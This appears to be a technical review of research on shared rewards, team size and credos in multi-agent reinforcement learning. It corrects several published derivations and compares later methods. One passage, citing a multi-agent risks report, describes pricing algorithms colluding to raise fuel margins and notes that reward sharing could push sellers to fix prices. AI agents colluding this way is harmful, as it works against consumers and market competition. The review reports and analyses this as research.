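Under full common interest, an agent gets the same reward for an apple no matter which agent picks it. Four agents settled into cleaning, and Radke and colleagues suggest that the pickers' shared rewards gave the cleaners little reason to try anything else. Moving a fifth of the weight to an agent's own reward doubles what it gets for picking an apple. That was enough to get two of the cleaners to switch to picking, while the other two still received enough from the others' apples to keep cleaning.

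A little selfishness helped agents escape a poor division of labour, but doubling it brought back some of the free-riding. With a credo of (0.2, 0.8, 0), two of the three teams split into a cleaner and a picker. The cleaner gets 0.4 for each apple its teammate picks. At (0.4, 0.6, 0) that falls to 0.3, and only one team made the split. In another team, the would-be cleaner kept leaving to pick apples, and the third team did no regular cleaning. The population had fewer than two full-time cleaners, and everyone got fewer apples.

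The apple counts are harder to reconcile with the rewards. For both of the better credos in the table, Radke and colleagues report four pickers with about 600 apples each, which would average about 400 per agent, well above the rewards of 305.5 and 299.4. The counts come from one run chosen as typical, whereas the rewards appear to be averages over all eight runs. Some of the other runs may have gone much worse, which would make the good division of labour less reliable than the typical run suggests.

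### The incentives behind a credo

The follow-up paper also extends the condition for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the published version, an agent gains by cooperating if

φ × (ν − 2c/(b + c)) + ω × (b − c)/2 ≥ ψ × c

There is a mistake in the algebra. Earlier in the appendix, the team term is

φ × [ν(b − c)/2 − c + νc]

and the bracket equals (b + c)/2 × (ν − 2c/(b + c)). The published condition drops the factor (b + c)/2 from this term without dividing the other terms by it. That would be harmless if the team term stood alone, but here it changes how much the team counts relative to the other two. With b = 5 and c = 1 the missing factor is 3, so the condition gives the team reward a third of its proper influence.

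For those values, with ν = 0.5 and no weight on the population, the published condition becomes (1 − ψ)/6 ≥ ψ, so defection earns more than cooperation once the self-weight exceeds 1/7. With the factor restored, the condition becomes (1 − ψ)/2 ≥ ψ and the limit rises to 1/3. Using the learners' actual team reward, which averages over all five members in these experiments, puts the limit at 3/13, or about 0.23. Radke and colleagues write that defection already earns more at a self-weight of 0.2 in this setting, but under both corrected versions it does not. Radke's thesis repeats this condition and the earlier one unchanged.

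The population term has a similar problem. The published condition assumes that an agent that cares about everyone splits payoffs only with its partner, but the agent's reward is averaged over 25 agents. With c = 1 and a credo of (0.2, 0, 0.8), an agent that cooperates loses 0.2 through its own reward and gains only 0.8 × 4/25, or about 0.13, through the population's, so defecting is better. With a credo of (0.2, 0.8, 0), an agent that cooperates with a teammate loses the same 0.2 but gains 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64, so cooperating is better. The published condition predicts the reverse in both cases.

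The experimental results are consistent with the recalculation. With a self-weight of 0.2 and c = 1, Radke and colleagues found more cooperation when most of the remaining weight was on the team than when it was on the population. An agent noticeably affects the average of five rewards but barely affects the average of 25. This makes the practical case for teams clearer than the published condition does, because slightly selfish agents can still have good reason to help a few teammates when their share in everyone's welfare is too small to matter.

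All of these results come from very uniform populations. Radke and colleagues made every team in a run the same size to avoid complications in how agents meet. In the follow-up paper, every agent in a run also had the same credo, which stayed fixed throughout training. Neither paper tested what happens when selfish outsiders try to exploit a population that has learned to cooperate, but the calculations above suggest that the outsiders would profit.

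Radke's thesis runs a partial version of such a test, mixing selfish teams, teams that care only about their own members and teams that care about everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Radke reports that the team-focused agents learned not to be exploited by the selfish ones and still cooperated with other team-focused teams. They could do this because they saw which team each partner came from and learned a different response to each team. An exploiter inside a cooperative team would be harder to deal with, because outsiders would see the same team number for it as for its cooperative teammates.

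## 2023 to 2026: why large teams learn badly, and what later work adds

In the 2022 experiments, six agents that shared all their rewards earned less in Cleanup than six agents split into smaller teams, even though full sharing had removed every conflict of interest. Radke, Larson, Brecht and Kyle Tilbury, also at Waterloo, offered an explanation at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2023. They argued that sharing helps an agent learn a useful job that brings it no direct reward, but that in a large team an agent can hardly tell what its own actions achieved.

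### A switch and a reward

Their example has two places. An agent that visits the first turns on a switch and earns nothing. If the switch is on, an agent that visits the second collects a reward r and turns the switch off. The first place resembles the river in Cleanup, and the second resembles the orchard.

A lone agent gets 0 when it visits the switch, and has to work out that the visit made a later reward possible. In a team of n, an agent at the switch gets at least r/n whenever a teammate collects a reward r at the other place. The four authors reason that this makes the visit seem rewarding, so the agent repeats it and learns its role.

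Theorem 1 states that there are environments in which adding teammates makes an agent more likely to receive a reward while doing such an enabling job. It assumes that agents start with random policies and explore everything, that rewards arrive during the episode and any agent can collect them, and that the job pays a lone agent the lowest possible reward. The proof also gives every teammate the same independent probability ζ of being away from the reward. The chance that at least one teammate is there is then

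1 − ζ^(n−1)

With ζ = 0.5, this is 50% for a team of two, 87.5% for four and 97% for six, so the first few teammates bring most of the benefit.

The proof counts how often an agent receives a share of a teammate's reward, but it doesn't compare the enabling job at the switch with idling. An agent gets the same share when a teammate collects a reward, whether the agent is at the switch or doing nothing useful. Visiting the switch is worthwhile because it leads to more rewards afterwards.

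### What one member can learn

The opposing effect comes from credit assignment. A picker in a team of six gets only a sixth of each apple it collects, mixed in with whatever its five teammates earned at that moment. The paper calls a game "information sparse" if an agent's actions carry too little information about its reward on average, or if this information varies too little between actions. Theorem 2 states that the information a team's actions carry about its reward falls to zero as the team grows without limit.

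Together, the theorems suggest a best team size but don't give a number. The best size depends on thresholds that differ between environments, and the paper leaves measuring them to future work.

The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that the team reward is an average and that members' own rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. If each reward has variance σ², the average over n members has variance σ²/n, so it approaches a constant as the team grows. (The paper mistakenly gives σ²/√n, but the variance still shrinks.) If the team reward were a total, its variance would grow with the team and this argument would fail.

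The last step has a more serious problem, which means Theorem 2 fails as stated. The step measures information by entropy, or uncertainty about the team reward, using a formula for continuous quantities that falls towards minus infinity, not zero. For whole-number rewards, such as apples, the entropy rises with team size because more totals become possible. If each member gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, the entropy is 1 bit for one agent and 2.3 bits for six.

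The team reward does carry less information about a single member's reward as the team grows. In the same example, it gives an agent 1 bit of information about its own reward when it is alone, 0.5 bits in a pair and 0.14 bits in a team of six. These figures are the same for totals and averages, since dividing by a known team size loses no information. In general, an agent in a team of n needs roughly n times as much experience as it would alone to detect the effect of its own action on its own reward, so a team of 30 needs about 15 times as much as a team of two.

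That makes learning slow, but not impossible. The paper uses Theorem 2 as part of its argument that even unlimited computation would not guarantee the best joint policy. But the theorem gives a limit for infinitely large teams, so it can't establish this for a team of six, where some information always remains.

The assumption of independent rewards also fits Cleanup poorly, because a clean river raises everyone's harvest at once. The team's average reward therefore keeps fluctuating however large the team is, and a cleaner's effect on it need not shrink as fast as a picker's as the team grows.

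### Tests with a single team

In three of the paper's four test environments, all the agents belonged to one team, whose size varied across runs. No agent could gain by free-riding on teammates, so these runs show how hard it is to learn to coordinate, not that agents can overcome a conflict of interest.

The simplest environment, 4-States, has the switch, the reward and two useless places. Agents choose at random 30% of the time, and 10% of moves go astray. A lone agent reached 25.2% of the best possible reward, so it had learned almost nothing, since moving at random would earn it 25%. A random agent is at the reward a quarter of the time and finds the switch on in half of those visits, while the best policy collects a reward every second step. Two teammates learned much more. They reached 66.5%, compared with a little under 30% for two agents moving at random.

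Larger teams visited the switch too often and the reward too rarely. Random movement would also produce this pattern. In a team of eight, for example, one agent at the switch is enough, but random movement puts two there on average.

In Cleanup, the average reward was highest with two or four agents, half of them cleaning and half picking. With three agents, two cleaned and only one picked. With six, three cleaned, and in the run described in detail, two of the three kept to the same stretch of river. The 2022 paper reported four cleaners in most six-agent runs. Both papers found too many cleaners, but the exact split varied between experiments.

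The third environment, Neural MMO, is a large map where agents gather food and water. An agent earns a reward only when it increases its stock of whichever it has less of. A lone agent never learned to collect both. Teams of two to four did best, with members specializing in food or water, while agents in teams of five and nine interfered with each other.

These tests don't isolate the effect of sharing rewards. Going from one agent to two adds a helper as well as a shared reward, and the experiments included no pairs with separate rewards. The Cleanup map also stayed the same as the team grew, so average rewards may have fallen partly because more agents competed for the same apples. The 2022 experiments are better evidence on both points because they kept the population at six and changed only the sharing.

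The fourth environment was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with more than one team, a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Agents with a single teammate, whom they met about 3% of the time, learned to cooperate widely. Agents in teams of 30 ended up acting almost at random. Yet in 2022, with the same payoffs, a single team of 30 had earned about as much as smaller teams. This may be because cooperating with a teammate raises the average reward of a team of 30 by 4/30, while defecting on an outsider raises it by only 1/30. The size at which teams stop learning well seems to depend on how much each action changes the team's average reward.

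### Agents that adjust their own credo

If the best way to share rewards depends on the environment, agents might learn it themselves. In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, a workshop paper without Larson, Radke and Tilbury (2023) gave each agent two layers that both learn from rewards. The lower layer chooses actions in Cleanup. Every 96 episodes, the upper layer receives the agent's current credo and its recent reward, and can move a weight of 0.2 between self, team and population.

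They also changed the sharing rule so that agents could have different credos. Each agent now puts part of its reward into a team pool and part into a population pool, according to its weights. It gets back a share of each pool proportional to its weight relative to the other members' weights.

Six agents in three teams of two started with a credo that put all its weight on the population. By the end they earned 320 on average, compared with 264 for agents whose credo stayed fixed at that starting point. Agents with a credo fixed at full team focus earned more than both groups, though slightly less equally. In the one run described in detail, three agents cleaned at first, then one switched to picking, leaving the better split of two cleaners and four pickers.

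These results come from only four runs, and Radke and Tilbury call them preliminary. The experiment also lacks a comparison with agents whose credos change at random. Since the earlier credo paper found several mixtures that beat full common interest, almost any change from the starting credos might have helped.

The new rule also gives pickers a reason to become selfish. Suppose three pickers collect 528 apples each and everyone receives the average of 264. If one picker moves a fifth of its weight to itself and nobody changes their behaviour, its reward rises to about 310 and everyone else's falls to about 255. Each picker can gain by sharing less, but the cleaners have no reason to clean unless they get a share of the apples, so the social dilemma is now in the choice of credo rather than the choice of action. Longer runs could show whether agents drift towards selfishness.

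### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives terms for separating these problems. Larson is one of its many authors, listed among the advisors, though according to the report authorship does not mean agreement with every claim. The report uses "miscoordination" for agents with the same goal that fail to achieve it together. "Conflict" covers any outcome among agents with partly different goals where some could do better without others doing worse. "Collusion" is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers keeping prices high.

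On these definitions, the team of six in Cleanup suffers from miscoordination, while six selfish agents suffer from conflict. Hammond and colleagues list credit assignment as one source of miscoordination. They expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but greater capability could worsen conflict and collusion. The difficulty with large teams may therefore fade sooner than the dilemma the teams were meant to solve.

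Their examples involve more capable systems than the Waterloo agents. In their own driving experiment, two language models had to make way for emergency vehicles. The models failed in 2 of 40 simulations without special training, but in 31 of 40 after one had learned American rules and the other Indian rules. For conflict, they cite tests in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishery. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. For collusion, they cite German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

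According to the report, changing agents' objectives, as reward sharing does, is unlikely to help when self-interested companies build their agents independently and the agents act freely. The Waterloo experiments rest on the assumption that someone can set those objectives. Reward sharing can also be harmful in a market, where two sellers that learned from their average profit would have a strong incentive to fix prices.

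In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Larson* (2026), recorded at a conference in 2025, Larson named trust and commitment as a major risk. An agent may do its part only if it trusts another to do the same, and researchers lack good ways for agents to reason about this. Larson also warned that agents with similar interests can end up with a very bad outcome if they slightly misread each other's intentions. She gave the Prisoner's Dilemma as the classic example, but the driving experiment is a closer match, because defection pays in the Prisoner's Dilemma even when both players understand each other perfectly.

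Larson said she had just begun to think about using machine learning to design institutions, or shared rules, and had no concrete results yet. In the Waterloo experiments, the researchers chose the team structure by hand. The 2023 theory paper had already proposed future work on algorithms that would choose it.

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) is part of Larson's research on collective decisions. It studies a system that repeatedly picks one option for a whole group while learning how much each member likes each option. Its rule gives every member an equal share of the probability, which goes to that member's favourite. If two members want A and one wants B, the system picks A two-thirds of the time, although always picking A could give a higher average reward. The members take no actions of their own, so nobody can free-ride, and the paper doesn't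 continue the work on teams. It is still relevant to what a learned institution should aim for.

### Other routes to cooperation

Recent outside studies mostly use other methods to approach the same problems. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, cite the 2022 teams paper as related work but don't use or test its method. Their agents stay self-interested and adjust each other's rewards through a protocol called DRIVE. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average and that reward. DRIVE then subtracts the largest shortfall from the first agent's reward and compensates the neighbour that fell short.

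In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, this swaps the players' payoffs when only one defects. With the payoffs used earlier, the defector gets −1 and the cooperator gets 5, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in games with up to 12 agents, while rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated during training. DRIVE kept agents cooperating, apart from brief dips when rewards came close to zero. A rival method with fixed payments between agents usually deteriorated. In principle, team rewards should also work under such changes, because multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change the incentives.

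DRIVE is more relevant to the Waterloo findings because its penalty depends on the most exploited neighbour, so it doesn't shrink as the population grows. Its weakness is that agents have to follow the protocol. According to the DRIVE paper's own analysis, a defector in the two-player game that doesn't report its reward keeps the full 5, more than the 4 from mutual cooperation.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without sharing or payments. The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma and could remember the whole game. They faced another learner half the time and a randomly drawn fixed strategy the other half, without being told which. They learned to work out what the other player was doing and respond to it, which let an opponent exploit them by steering their responses. When two agents tried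 to exploit each other this way, they pushed each other towards cooperation.

Across ten runs, agents trained this way learned to cooperate. They ended in mutual defection if they trained only against another learner, or if they were told whom they faced. The Waterloo agents could not see past actions, so they could not influence one another this way. The result limits what the team experiments can show, because self-interested agents that can remember and adapt don't need shared rewards to cooperate. So far the evidence comes from a two-player game, where it is clear who defected.

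Teams of language models are the closest recent parallel. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained groups of four copies of a small model to decide when to work alone, send messages or read them. In one task, each agent held a number and the team had to list all the numbers. In the other, agents searched a branching maze for an exit. Every agent received the same reward, which was 0 if the team failed and otherwise 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.25 for the text the team generated.

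The shared reward led agents to exchange information and take on complementary roles, while individual rewards created a social dilemma that undermined cooperation. With eight agents, the trained teams solved over 25 times as many of the number problems as the strongest alternative. In the maze, communication cut repeated work by nearly half. These results support the Waterloo finding that agents with a shared reward can learn roles nobody assigned to them.

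Jha and colleagues chose not to use an average because, they argue, it rewards each agent for being right itself, so agents solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus. Under their rule, one agent's success earns the full reward for a team of any size. But every member still gets the same credit, even one that contributed nothing. The researchers also trained only teams of four, then added members afterwards, up to a total of 16. The study therefore shows that learned teamwork can carry over to larger teams, but leaves open whether large teams can learn it themselves.

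*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) avoids the problem of size in another way. Each agent updates its estimates only after steps on which all agents took the same action, and learns which action it would want everyone to take. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that action is cooperation, and in a simulated fishery, up to 200 agents learned to fish sustainably. With so many agents, random choices would almost never match, so the agents have to coordinate their exploration. Any agent that defects can also exploit those using the method. The method suits a fishery where everyone should do the same thing, but it could not learn the division of labour that worked best in Cleanup.
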